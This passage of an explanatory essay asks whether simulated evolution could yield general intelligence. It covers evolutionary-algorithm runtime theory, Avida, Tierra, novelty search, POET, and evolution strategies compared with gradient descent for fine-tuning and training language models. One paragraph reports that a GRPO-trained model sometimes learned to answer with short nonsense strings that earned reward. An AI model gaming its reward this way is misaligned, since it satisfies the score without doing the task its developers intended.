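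Evolving software from scratch looks more like the first of these problems. Yampolskiy infers from this that people are unlikely to evolve advanced AI, and expects genetic programming to be a product of general intelligence rather than its cause. This inference is weaker than his evidence about software, because a mind doesn't have to be a list of instructions that fails when one is wrong. In a neural network, a small change to one weight usually changes the behaviour slightly or not at all, much as slightly lengthening a wire does in an antenna. Natural selection produced human intelligence by changing nervous systems rather than code.

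## Why simulated evolution stops producing new complexity

Even when small changes have small effects, simulated populations tend to improve quickly and then plateau, however long they run, while life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Some researchers think faster computers would do little to change this because simulations lack the conditions that let natural evolution keep producing novelty, above all intermediate stages that are useful in themselves and a steady supply of new problems.

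### How the landscape sets the search time

A very simple evolutionary algorithm shows how much depends on the fitness landscape. It keeps one parent, a string of n bits, and makes one child at a time by flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) proves that on OneMax, where the score is the number of ones, the algorithm's running time grows no faster than n ln n.

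The proof adds up the expected number of attempts for each improvement. If s bits are still wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else is about s/(en), where n is the length of the string and e is about 2.718. For a string of 100 bits, an improvement takes about five attempts when half the bits are wrong and about 270 when only one is. The total is roughly e n ln n, or 1,250 evaluations. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives about 1,070.

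If only the string of all ones scores a point, the same program needs about 1.58 × 2^100 evaluations, or 2 × 10^30, according to a formula in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020). Random guessing would be faster, because 37% of the program's children are exact copies of their parent and test nothing new. A machine that scored a billion strings a second would solve the smooth problem in about a microsecond, but would take about 60 trillion years to find the all-ones string here. A machine a trillion times faster could search for a string of only 140 bits in the same time.

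Landscapes with valleys lie between these extremes. If k bits of an n-bit string have to change together before the score improves, the improvement takes about e × n^k evaluations. For 100 bits, that is 27,000 when two bits must change, 2.7 million for three and 3 × 10^20 for ten. Evolution can therefore cross narrow valleys by luck but not wide ones.

How mutations are generated also matters. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2018) builds on a theoretical model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. In his model, when mutations are uniformly random, the time needed to approach a target grows exponentially with the problem's size. If mutations come from randomly chosen computer programs instead, so that changes with a short description are more common, the time grows only slightly faster than the square of the problem's size. The model is highly idealised,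 but in it, better variation produces an improvement that faster computers could not.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible fitness landscape, ignoring repeated tests of the same string. For example, there are four two-bit strings, so if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible landscapes. If a program tries 00 and scores 1, eight landscapes remain possible. The neighbouring string 01 scores 1 in four of these, and so does the more distant 11. The good score therefore gives no reason to look nearby, and moving to higher-scoring neighbours works no better than guessing.

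William Dembski, a defender of intelligent design, used the theorem to argue that evolution can't search any more efficiently than random trial and error. *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Wilke 2014) gives the standard reply that evolution operates only on biological landscapes, which tend to be fairly smooth. Nearly all the landscapes the theorem averages over are tables of unrelated numbers, but in a world with regular physics, making a wing slightly longer usually changes its lift only slightly.

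The theorem does imply, though, that selection works well only on some landscapes, so its success on Earth depended partly on Earth's landscape. An engineer who builds a different world can't assume that its landscape will be as favourable.

### Which targets selection can reach

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to define the limits of selection in *Evolvability* (2009). He treated an organism as a rule that turns conditions into responses, such as which proteins to make when certain chemicals are present. Each environment has an ideal rule, and an organism's score is how often it agrees with that rule. Valiant called a class of ideal rules evolvable if selection can get close to any of them from any starting point with a limited population and number of generations. Both can grow only polynomially with the number of conditions, n (like n² or n³ rather than 2^n). He applied the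 word "evolvable" to ideal rules, whereas biologists usually apply it to organisms and encodings.

If each chemical is independently present half the time, the rule "respond if chemicals A, C and F are all present" is evolvable, but parity, "respond if an odd number of the chemicals in a certain set are present", is not. Suppose an organism has the right set except for one extra chemical. Its answer is wrong whenever the extra chemical is present, so it is right exactly half the time. An organism with an entirely wrong set does equally well, so the fitness landscape is again flat except at the correct set.

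Parity is easy for some learners. Someone who saw a little over a hundred examples with the correct answers could find the set among 100 chemicals by solving simultaneous equations. Selection fails because it uses only the total score and ignores the details of individual cases. Nobody knows whether any step towards intelligence resembles parity. Since natural selection did produce intelligence, at least one route must avoid such steps or get past them by luck.

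*The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) asks how long evolution takes to find a new biological function rather than improve an old one. In the paper's basic model, a genetic sequence counts as a success if it matches a target in at least a certain share of its positions. All other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts at random until it finds a successful one.

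DNA has four letters, so a random sequence differs from the target in about three-quarters of its positions. Drift pulls populations back towards that figure. If half the letters are wrong, for example, a mutation is equally likely to hit a right letter or a wrong one. Hitting a right letter always spoils it, while hitting a wrong letter corrects it only one time in three. Mutations therefore lead away from the target three times as often as towards it. The supplement, *Detailed proofs for “The time scale of evolutionary innovation”*, gives the expected number of generations:

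| Share of letters that may be wrong | 100 letters | 1,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 10^18 | 6 × 10^170 |
| One-half | 7 × 10^7 | 10^65 |
| Three-quarters | 183 | 2,666 |

Bacteria have had at most about 10^14 generations since life began. Even if 10^24 separate populations searched throughout that time, the chance that any of them would find the half-right region for 1,000 letters is at most one in 10^26. This is a serious objection to relying on parallel computers alone.

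Chatterjee and colleagues also proposed that evolution can find a new function quickly if something, such as gene duplication, keeps producing new starting points a few mutations away. If the target is two mutations away in a sequence of 1,000 letters, each attempt has at least one chance in 16 million of reaching it directly. Most attempts drift away and fail, but tens of millions would usually be enough.

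Wilke accepts their mathematics but considers the conclusion close to a tautology, because it amounts to saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes where it can succeed. He thinks the open question in biology is how near good designs lie to one another, and no calculation on an assumed landscape can answer that. The evidence from nature is encouraging. He cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

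*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Why Evolution Is True, 2010) gives an example in which 20,000 genes need to change and one variant in 40 is an improvement. If all the genes had to change correctly in the same trial, the expected number of trials would have more than 30,000 digits. About 400 rounds are enough if selection keeps each improvement while the other genes continue to vary. Which figure applies depends on whether a part is useful before the whole is complete.

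### The Avida experiment

The best experimental test of this used Avida, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested whether a complex function could evolve in Avida and whether it needed useful intermediate stages.

Each digital organism was a program written in a language of 26 instructions. The program copied itself one instruction at a time, with occasional errors, and its offspring took over a nearby space. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each population held 3,600 organisms and ran for about 15,900 generations.

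An organism earned extra computing time, and so reproduced faster, if it performed a logic operation on numbers from its surroundings. The only logic instruction was NAND, which returns 0 if both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise, so organisms had to build every other logic operation from it. The hardest of the nine operations was EQU, which compares two 32-bit numbers and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. EQU takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing one of the simplest operations doubled an organism's computing time, while performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

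| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and six or seven of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it, even though they tested an average of 21.5 million genotypes each, compared with 12.2 million for those with all nine rewards. They tested more because their genomes tended to be smaller and they reproduced faster.

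No particular intermediate stage was essential to evolving EQU. The middle row of the table covers all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two simpler operations, and at least one population in ten evolved EQU in each case.

The researchers also traced one successful population's ancestry mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The mutation just before EQU disabled NAND and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer do so. The population had crossed a small fitness valley because a badly damaged organism happened to leave a descendant before it died.

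That first organism had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed EQU. But nearly all of the 35 were in place before any organism performed EQU, and 22 of them also served simpler operations. The program had evolved gradually, although someone who saw only the finished version might conclude that it could not have.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had made the result too easy by choosing a function with useful parts. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such parts. This is a good answer for biology, but an engineer has to find out what the useful parts are. Anyone can list the simpler operations for two-input logic, but nobody has a similar list for general intelligence. Avida also has nothing new to reward once a population performs all nine operations.

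### Plateaus in digital worlds

Avida's predecessor, Tierra, had no list of rewarded operations. In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described writing a self-copying program of 80 instructions, releasing it into a block of computer memory, and letting it evolve through copying errors and competition. Parasites of 45 instructions appeared, which had lost their copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts evolved resistance, and some programs began to exploit the parasites. Toffoli describes Tierra and its descendants as quite successful at inventing collaboration, antagonism, symbiosis and parasitism from scratch.

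After this early burst, Tierra produced mostly refinements. Programs succeeded mainly by copying themselves faster, and selection favoured shorter programs because they take less time to copy. Nothing in the memory block rewarded remembering the past or planning ahead. Ray later spread Tierra across a network of computers, where programs could benefit from sensing conditions on other machines, but he did not get the sustained growth in complexity he wanted.

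Stephanie Forrest and Risto Miikkulainen reviewed what simulated evolution has and hasn't copied from nature. According to ASU News' *Cyber-evolution*, they found progress on features such as co-evolution, in which species adapt to one another. They found much less on major transitions, in which individuals combine into a new kind of individual, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Biologists don't yet understand these transitions well enough for anyone to reproduce them in a computer.

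According to Toffoli, such combinations can be powerful because selection has already adapted each organism to its own way of life, so the partnership needs only fine tuning. Nobody has to design a fitness function for the intermediate stages. But the outcome is unpredictable, which is a problem for an engineer who wants one particular result.

A major transition may also change how evolution searches. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* (2025) examines the origin of complex cells by comparing genes and proteins across thousands of species. In simpler organisms, proteins grew longer as genes did. Around the time complex cells appeared, average protein length levelled off at around 500 amino acids, while genes kept growing by adding sequences that regulate their activity. The paper proposes that longer proteins had become too hard to find and that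 regulating existing ones opened an easier route. If this is right, evolution got past a plateau by changing what it varied. Running a genetic algorithm faster can't produce that change if its encoding is fixed.

### Measuring open-endedness

Deciding whether a system has stopped innovating is itself hard. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of open-ended evolution, and that some existing measures make sense only in Avida. Genome length is a poor measure because genomes can grow without gaining function, which is known as bloat. Another measure gives a system a higher score the less its description can be compressed, so a simple repeating pattern scores low and random noise scores highest. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, says that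 researchers need measures that pick out behaviour between the trivial and the random.

In the 1990s Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues proposed recording how long each inherited component stays in use. They compared the result with a "shadow" version of the same system, in which survival was random, to exclude effects that did not depend on selection. By this test, adaptations accumulated without limit in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his simulated world, Geb, passed the test. Geb's creatures could do little besides move, turn, fight and reproduce, so a system can evidently pass without producing anything like the novelty found in life.

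*TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions of open-endedness make researchers decide in advance what to count, although an open-ended system should produce kinds of novelty they did not anticipate. Counting several things at once helps a little. *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), for example, measures genotype diversity separately from phenotype diversity, since many different genotypes may produce the same behaviour. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) proposes steering evolution by a measure of this general kind. But any measure that steers selection becomes a fitness function, and organisms may evolve to satisfy it in some trivial way, as Sims's falling creatures did.

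### Rewarding novelty and variety

One proposed remedy is to stop rewarding progress towards the goal. Kenneth Stanley became interested in this through Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program produced variations on them. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes how he turned a picture resembling an alien's face into a sports car, after the eyes moved down and started to look like wheels. He doubted that he could have got there by aiming for a car. When he traced other striking images, he found that nearly all of them descended from pictures of something else.

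Stanley and Joel Lehman turned this into a method called novelty search. They evolved networks to steer simulated robots through a maze with misleading dead ends. A conventional program, which rewarded robots for finishing a short straight-line distance from the exit, solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search ignored the exit and rewarded robots for behaving differently from the most similar robots so far. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. The conventional program keeps rewarding robots that end up behind a wall near the exit, whereas novelty search stops rewarding them once others have ended up in the same place.

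The maze result shows that aiming directly at a goal can be a poor way to reach it, but it is much weaker evidence that searching for novelty leads to intelligence. A maze has a limited number of places to end up, so a search that keeps visiting new ones will probably find the exit. Describing a mind's behaviour with 100 features, each with ten possible values, would give 10^100 behaviours to try, nearly all useless. Someone also has to choose which features to use when measuring novelty, and the search will not look for variety in any others.

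MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, searches for candidates that are both varied and good. The programmer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The program keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell, and a new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. A mediocre design can therefore survive if it does something unusual, and its descendants may excel in another cell.

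In work by Antoine Cully, Clune and colleagues, the features were how much a six-legged robot used each leg. The program collected about 13,000 ways of walking, including the elbow walk. When the researchers damaged a real robot, it tried a few promising gaits from the collection and was usually walking again in under two minutes. This gain came from the method rather than from computing power. But the grid had a fixed number of cells, and every cell held a way of walking. Once the program had filled the grid, it could only improve the gaits already there.

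### Rivals and generated problems

Co-evolution supplies new problems without a designer, as Hillis's evolving tests did for his sorting networks. Toffoli argues that this works because most other environmental changes are either too slow to force much adaptation or so fast that they cause extinction. Competition tends to keep the right pace, because rivals can become harder to beat only as fast as they evolve. It can also correct itself. If crabs become too good at crushing oysters, the oysters disappear and stronger claws stop being an advantage.

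But competition does not guarantee progress. A population can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one other and loses to another. DeepMind's researchers had this problem with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its players kept getting better on average, but the researchers could always train an opponent that exploited a particular player's weaknesses. They then maintained a population with many different strategies, and an updated AlphaStar reached the top 0.2% of active players on a gaming platform. AlphaStar also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and more training could only produce new ways to play StarCraft II.

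Stanley, Clune, Lehman and Rui Wang built POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer) to generate problems as well as solutions. It starts with flat ground and a simulated two-legged walker. It mutates the ground to create new obstacle courses and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. An evolution strategy trains a walker on each course, and POET sometimes tests a walker on another walker's course.

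In one case described by Quanta Magazine, a walker crossed flat ground by dragging a knee. POET moved it to a course with short stumps, where it had to learn to stand upright. When it returned to flat ground, it was much faster than before. Training on flat ground alone might never have corrected the knee-dragging, since it worked well enough. Wang and colleagues also found that POET solved some courses that walkers trained directly on them could not, and that training on a simple series of increasingly difficult courses often failed too.

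The original POET could generate only a limited range of hills, gaps and stumps. In 2020 Wang and colleagues gave it a more flexible encoding for terrain, along with other changes, and it kept creating and solving new courses for much longer. This supports the view that the plateau came from the design. But even the improved system evolved only walkers that crossed uneven ground and could not build anything, communicate or set problems for one another. POET is the best-developed example of the environment generation that Clune's AI-generating algorithms need, and its environments are still very far from a world in which general intelligence would be an advantage.

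### Replicators from random code and other recent results

Hannun suggests that designers might leave more for evolution to discover, including the encoding and the way organisms reproduce. In the extreme case, which he calls emergent evolution, the designer supplies only the basic rules of a world, and even self-copying has to arise on its own. This avoids bad design choices but needs much more computation, most of which would simulate uninteresting behaviour.

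Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported such a case in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a computer with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. With no fitness function, the system repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds. They could arise even with mutation switched off, because the programs altered one another. The researchers saw none in another language with only one type of instruction, and suspected that its shortest self-copying program was too long to arise by chance.

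The experiment makes the start of selection look less mysterious, but Tierra already started with a self-copying program. The experiment doesn't show how to get past the plateau that follows.

*Genesis* (2026) examines that later stage. In its first experiment, twelve populations evolved for 10,000 generations while the program gradually removed the external fitness function. Seven remained active afterwards, a significantly better result than four comparison methods achieved, including novelty search and MAP-Elites. With only twelve runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The paper also notes that remaining active is not the same as being open-ended.

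The next *Genesis* experiment let organisms release a long-lasting chemical into their surroundings. Behaviour should have become more complex if changing the environment creates new problems, but the average complexity score was 0.068 both in the real runs and in sham runs where releasing the chemical had no effect. The paper concludes that a changeable environment is not enough unless the value of a trait also depends on how common it is among other organisms.

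Other models do produce growth, but of a limited kind. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) continues a line of work by Hiroki Sayama, in which groups of simple particles can act as individuals and combine into larger groups. A hash function, which turns any input into an effectively random number, gives each group its fitness score. Group size has no upper limit, so evolution can't run out of new groups to try, and in one version of the model the replicating groups kept growing. But a hash function gives similar groups unrelated scores, and a larger group isn't better at anything except getting a high score. Groups in this model can therefore keep growing without gaining useful complexity.

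TerraLingua puts language models into a shared world without set objectives. Its agents start with extensive human knowledge, so their inventions are poor evidence of what selection can produce from scratch.

### Too small or badly designed

These simulations may stagnate because their worlds are tiny. One Avida population executed about 10^10 instructions in total, while Cotra estimates that animal nervous systems have performed 10^31 times as much computation. Forrest and Miikkulainen point out that evolutionary programs usually apply strong selection to small populations, which suppresses the random drift that can carry a population across flat parts of a fitness landscape. Natural evolution also has long periods of little change. Toffoli notes that a typical species hardly changes in the few million years it exists. On Hannun's timeline, large multicellular organisms appeared only about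 3.5 billion years after Earth formed, so life might well have seemed stagnant during its first billion years.

The Avida result is weaker evidence against this reply than it appears. With all nine rewards, 23 populations found EQU while testing about 600 million genotypes in total. With a reward for EQU alone, no population found it in about 1.1 billion. If the true rate in that case were one success per 360 million genotypes, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5%. So the data show that useful intermediate stages made the search at least a dozen times more productive, but the true factor could be twenty, which a larger computer could easily make up, or a trillion.

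Repeating the EQU-only experiment at several sizes would settle whether lack of scale explains the original failure in Avida. The original ran on 64 Pentium III processors, so a run a thousand times as large should be feasible now. If testing ten times as many genotypes produced about ten times as many successes, lack of scale would be a good explanation. If EQU never appeared in the larger runs, while small populations with all nine rewards still evolved it in about half of runs, that explanation would be much less plausible.

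A world without a target needs a broader experiment. Researchers could take one system, increase its population, world size and run length in tenfold steps, and plot the complexity it reaches against the computation it uses. At each size, they could also change one condition at a time without adding computation, for example by letting the encoding evolve or replacing fixed tests with evolving rivals. They would have to choose the measures of complexity beforehand and, at every size, run a shadow version in which survival is random. If complexity kept rising with scale under the original conditions, the limit would be computing power, and the slope would give a rough estimate of how much computation further gains would take. If every size stopped at about the same level and changing a condition raised it, the limit would be the method.

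Existing results favour the second outcome, since Hillis's evolving tests, Avida's extra rewards and POET's new terrain encoding each raised a plateau at far below nature's scale. In each case, though, people identified and supplied what was missing, and the improved system was still confined to sorting, logic or walking. Scale and conditions may also depend on each other, because a larger population is little use in a world with nothing more to discover, and a richer world takes more computation to explore. No finite run could prove that a plateau is permanent, but an engineer choosing between a bigger computer and a better simulated world only needs to know which raises the plateau more for the same money.

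## Evolution compared with gradient descent

Instead of building a bigger computer or a better simulated world for evolution, an engineer could use gradient descent. Developers trained today's leading language models mainly this way, and these models can write software, solve mathematics problems and hold a conversation. No evolutionary run has produced a system with comparable abilities. Evolution may therefore be a workable but unnecessary route to general intelligence.

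These results are not conclusive by themselves, because developers have spent far more on gradient descent than on evolution. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect gradient descent to need less computation, since it gets much more information from each test.

### What one test reveals

Gradient descent runs a network forwards on some data to measure the error, then backwards through the layers to compute a correction for every weight. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are. A network with a billion weights therefore gets a billion separate corrections for about as much computation as three forward passes. An evolution strategy that changes all the weights slightly at random and runs the network forwards gets only a single score.

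A linear function shows how much error comes from estimating a gradient with random nudges. Suppose the score is the sum of four parameters, so the true gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), but the program can measure only the score. It nudges the first, third and fourth parameters up by one and the second down by one, and the score rises by 2. It then multiplies every nudge by this total change, which gives the estimate (2, −2, 2, 2). The second number has the wrong sign because the score rose even though lowering the second parameter reduced it. The squared errors add up to 1 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 12, which is three times the squared length of the true gradient. The average ratio over all 16 possible sets of nudges is also three.

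For n parameters the average ratio is n − 1, and averaging the estimates from N random nudges divides it by N:

$$\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{\text{squared length of the gradient}}=\frac{n-1}{N}$$

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) prove in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* that this also holds for smooth curved functions if the nudges are very small. The estimate for each parameter contains its own effect plus the effects of the n − 1 others, each with a random sign. The other effects cancel on average, but in any one trial they leave an error whose expected square is the sum of their squares.

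A network ten times as large needs ten times as many nudges to its weights to estimate the gradient with the same accuracy. Each nudge also takes ten times as much computation to test, so one update takes a hundred times as much. With a billion weights, it takes about a billion nudges just to make the error in the estimate as small as the gradient itself. Testing each nudge and its opposite takes two billion forward passes, compared with the equivalent of three for gradient descent.

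The formula overstates the error when most of the parameters have no effect on the score. Suppose only 1,000 of the billion weights affect it. Nudging the others doesn't change the score, so they add no noise to the estimates for those 1,000. With 30 nudges, the error ratio for the weights that matter is 999/30, or about 33, instead of 33 million. The other weights drift at random without affecting the score. The same is true if the score depends on 1,000 combinations of weights, and the program doesn't have to identify them. The number of directions that matter is called the effective dimension. On a curved landscape, it depends on how many directions the score curves in appreciably, because errors in the flat directions do little harm.

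Gradient descent also loses some of its advantage when the score comes from a game or from a check on a finished answer, because reinforcement learning then has to use estimates that are noisy too. Evolution strategies have done best on such tasks.

### Games in 2017

Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, showed that evolution strategies could compete with reinforcement learning on video games and simulated robots. The machines only had to send each other scores, because each could recreate the others' random changes to the network from shared random seeds. This made it easy to add machines. Training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. On Atari games, an hour of evolution on 720 cores gave results comparable to a day of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Evolution did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

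The evolution strategy needed between three and ten times as much experience of the games. Skipping the backward pass saved part of the extra computation. (Later papers disagree about the largest population in these experiments. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, give 10,000, and Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give 1,440.)

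In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such and colleagues at Uber used a plain genetic algorithm, with mutation but no crossover, to evolve networks of about four million weights. These networks played Atari games roughly as well as the reinforcement-learning methods of the time. The researchers also generated networks at random and kept the best one, which beat established methods on some of the games. Those games were evidently easier than people had thought, so success on them is weak evidence of what evolution can do.

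Results were less encouraging on tasks with a usable gradient. Qiu and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which an evolution strategy trained a network of three million weights and could approximate gradient descent's performance with a large enough population. In 2024 Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to adjust 9.5 million weights of a language network, and it did worse than Adam, a common form of gradient descent.

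### Adjusting a trained language model

Qiu and colleagues tried using evolution strategies to adjust every weight in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, although few people expected the method to work on networks with billions of weights. They used a population of only 30 and aimed to improve the models at Countdown, a puzzle in which a player has to reach a target using given numbers. For example, a player given 100, 50, 6 and 3 can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

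The experiments compared evolution with two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, using a score that depended only on the finished answer. GRPO has the model answer each question several times, then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. One model with 3 billion parameters started at 10% accuracy and reached 32.5% with GRPO and 60.5% with evolution. Evolution did best with all seven models and usually needed less than a fifth as many test answers to match reinforcement learning.

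By the formula for linear functions, an estimate from 30 nudges of 8 billion weights should be almost all noise, with an error ratio of about 270 million. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a low effective dimension may explain why the method worked, but they didn't test this. The explanation is plausible for fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already has the relevant abilities. These models had already learned arithmetic and language through gradient descent on an enormous amount of text, so evolution may have had to change only how they used those abilities.

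*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four tasks with two small models. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, six times by about four percentage points or less. Both studies fine-tuned these two models on Countdown, and the table gives the resulting accuracy. Where Qiu and colleagues tried two versions of GRPO, the table shows the better result.

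| Model | Study | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For Llama, the two studies report similar results for evolution but very different results for GRPO. For Qwen, both methods did better in the second study, but GRPO improved far more. Much of evolution's original lead therefore seems to have come from comparing it with a weak version of GRPO, although Qiu and colleagues had searched for good GRPO settings for each model. Even so, evolution came remarkably close to GRPO.

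Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution damaged other skills. While a Qwen model learned Countdown, they tested it on HellaSwag, which measures whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. With GRPO, its accuracy stayed stable. With evolution, it kept falling even after the model had stopped improving at Countdown, and ended about 10% below its best. By then evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. This is what one would expect if the weights can drift randomly in most directions without affecting the Countdown score, since some of those directions may matter for other skills. The evidence comes from one model and one older skill, and a larger population would drift less.

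Qiu and colleagues had reported that evolution caused less disruption than GRPO when they trained a model to give shorter answers. They measured how much the model's answers to similar questions changed, whereas HellaSwag tests a different skill, so both findings can be right. In the same experiment, GRPO sometimes learned to reply with short strings of nonsense symbols, and evolution never did. They think this is because an evolution strategy optimizes the average reward of many slightly different networks, so a trick that works for only one of them adds little.

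A related benefit is variety. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, measured how often at least one of several attempts at a problem is correct. A model that always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the rest scores 60% however many attempts it gets, while a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores 50% with one attempt and 99.9% with ten. Reinforcement learning tends to push models towards the first pattern. On school mathematics problems, models trained by evolution usually matched those trained by reinforcement learning at two attempts and did better with more, and the advantage persisted in models of up to 32 billion parameters. This matters for research problems, where one correct proof among a hundred attempts is enough. The study comes from the same laboratory as Qiu's, and its largest comparisons used already public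 reinforcement-learning models that nobody there had helped train.

The methods are also getting faster. Sarkar and colleagues replaced each fully random change to a table of weights with the product of one random column and one random row. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 17 million. Their method, EGGROLL, made training about a hundred times faster for large networks and populations. It raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition from 13% to 30%.

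Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the simpler nudges add only 0.1% to the expected squared error at that size if the score is a linear function of the weights. They also constructed a curved landscape on which the shortcut pushes a network away from a peak. Their improved method compares each nudge's score with the average score of the others instead of also testing the opposite nudge. This halved the error for the same number of tests and gave significantly better results in 11 of 14 fine-tuning experiments.

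Sarkar and colleagues show that the average update of an evolution strategy approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows and the random changes to them shrink. At this scale, the method is largely a way of estimating the gradient without computing derivatives. Its success is therefore weak evidence about forms of evolution that depend on crossover, separate lineages or rivals.

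### Training a language model from scratch

All these fine-tuning results start from a network that gradient descent has already trained. Attempts to train a network entirely without gradient descent are much rarer and far smaller. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from random weights, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model used only whole numbers and predicted text one character at a time. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per character, slightly lower than the 3.58 of a network trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step. At 3.40 bits, a model typically gives the correct next character a probability of about 9%.

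The evolved model took around 180 times as many hours on graphics processors (GPUs) as the model trained by gradient descent. The comparison also used a basic form of gradient descent instead of the improved forms that developers normally use for language models. Sarkar and colleagues present the result as a way to use extra computing power when data is scarce, which is reasonable, but even on their figures it uses that power inefficiently.

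Chaubard and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training networks with a total of about 8.4 million weights on educational web pages. They used a close relative of evolution strategies that tests each small change to the weights and its opposite. They also divided the network into smaller ones, each with its own share of the text and its own score. By the formula, dividing a network into two independent halves should halve the error ratio, and measurements on trained networks closely matched this kind of prediction.

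| Method | GPU-hours | Error (nats per byte) | Typical probability given to the correct next character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one network | 50 | 1.02 | 36% |
| Random nudges, one network | 50 | 2.12 | 12% |
| Random nudges, two networks | 100 | 1.83 | 16% |
| Random nudges, 256 networks | 41,900 | 1.71 | 18% |

The last run used more than 800 times as much GPU time as gradient descent and still did far worse. The hardware and training recipes differed, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain. Chaubard and colleagues even gave the runs with random nudges some help by training the output layer with an exact derivative.

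The result is also a reason to be cautious about early claims. In *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025) reported that recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time, could be trained by testing small random changes to their weights, and that this converged up to 19 times as fast as gradient descent. A year later, the same two researchers and Ré found that the method had no advantage over gradient descent in training language models from scratch.

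Chaubard and colleagues mention a few other attempts, including one with a 20-million-parameter model and one with GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. This work suggests that the number of weights matters much more when a network is trained from scratch than when it needs only a small adjustment, but it doesn't show that a larger run would fail.

### Evolution outside, learning inside

Evolutionary algorithms can also search for a network's design, while gradient descent trains the weights. A design is a set of discrete choices, such as how many layers to use and how to connect them, so there is no gradient to follow.

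In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), Real and colleagues at Google started with a population of very simple networks. Mutations added, removed or altered layers and connections, and gradient descent trained each network before it was scored. The best network correctly classified 94.6% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, which was close to the best human designs. The following year, the group evolved AmoebaNet in a search that tested 20,000 designs. An enlarged version set a record of 83.9% on ImageNet, a much harder test. Evolution found good designs faster than reinforcement learning did on the same hardware, although both ended at about the same accuracy. People had narrowed the search by fixing the overall layout, which left evolution to design two repeated modules.

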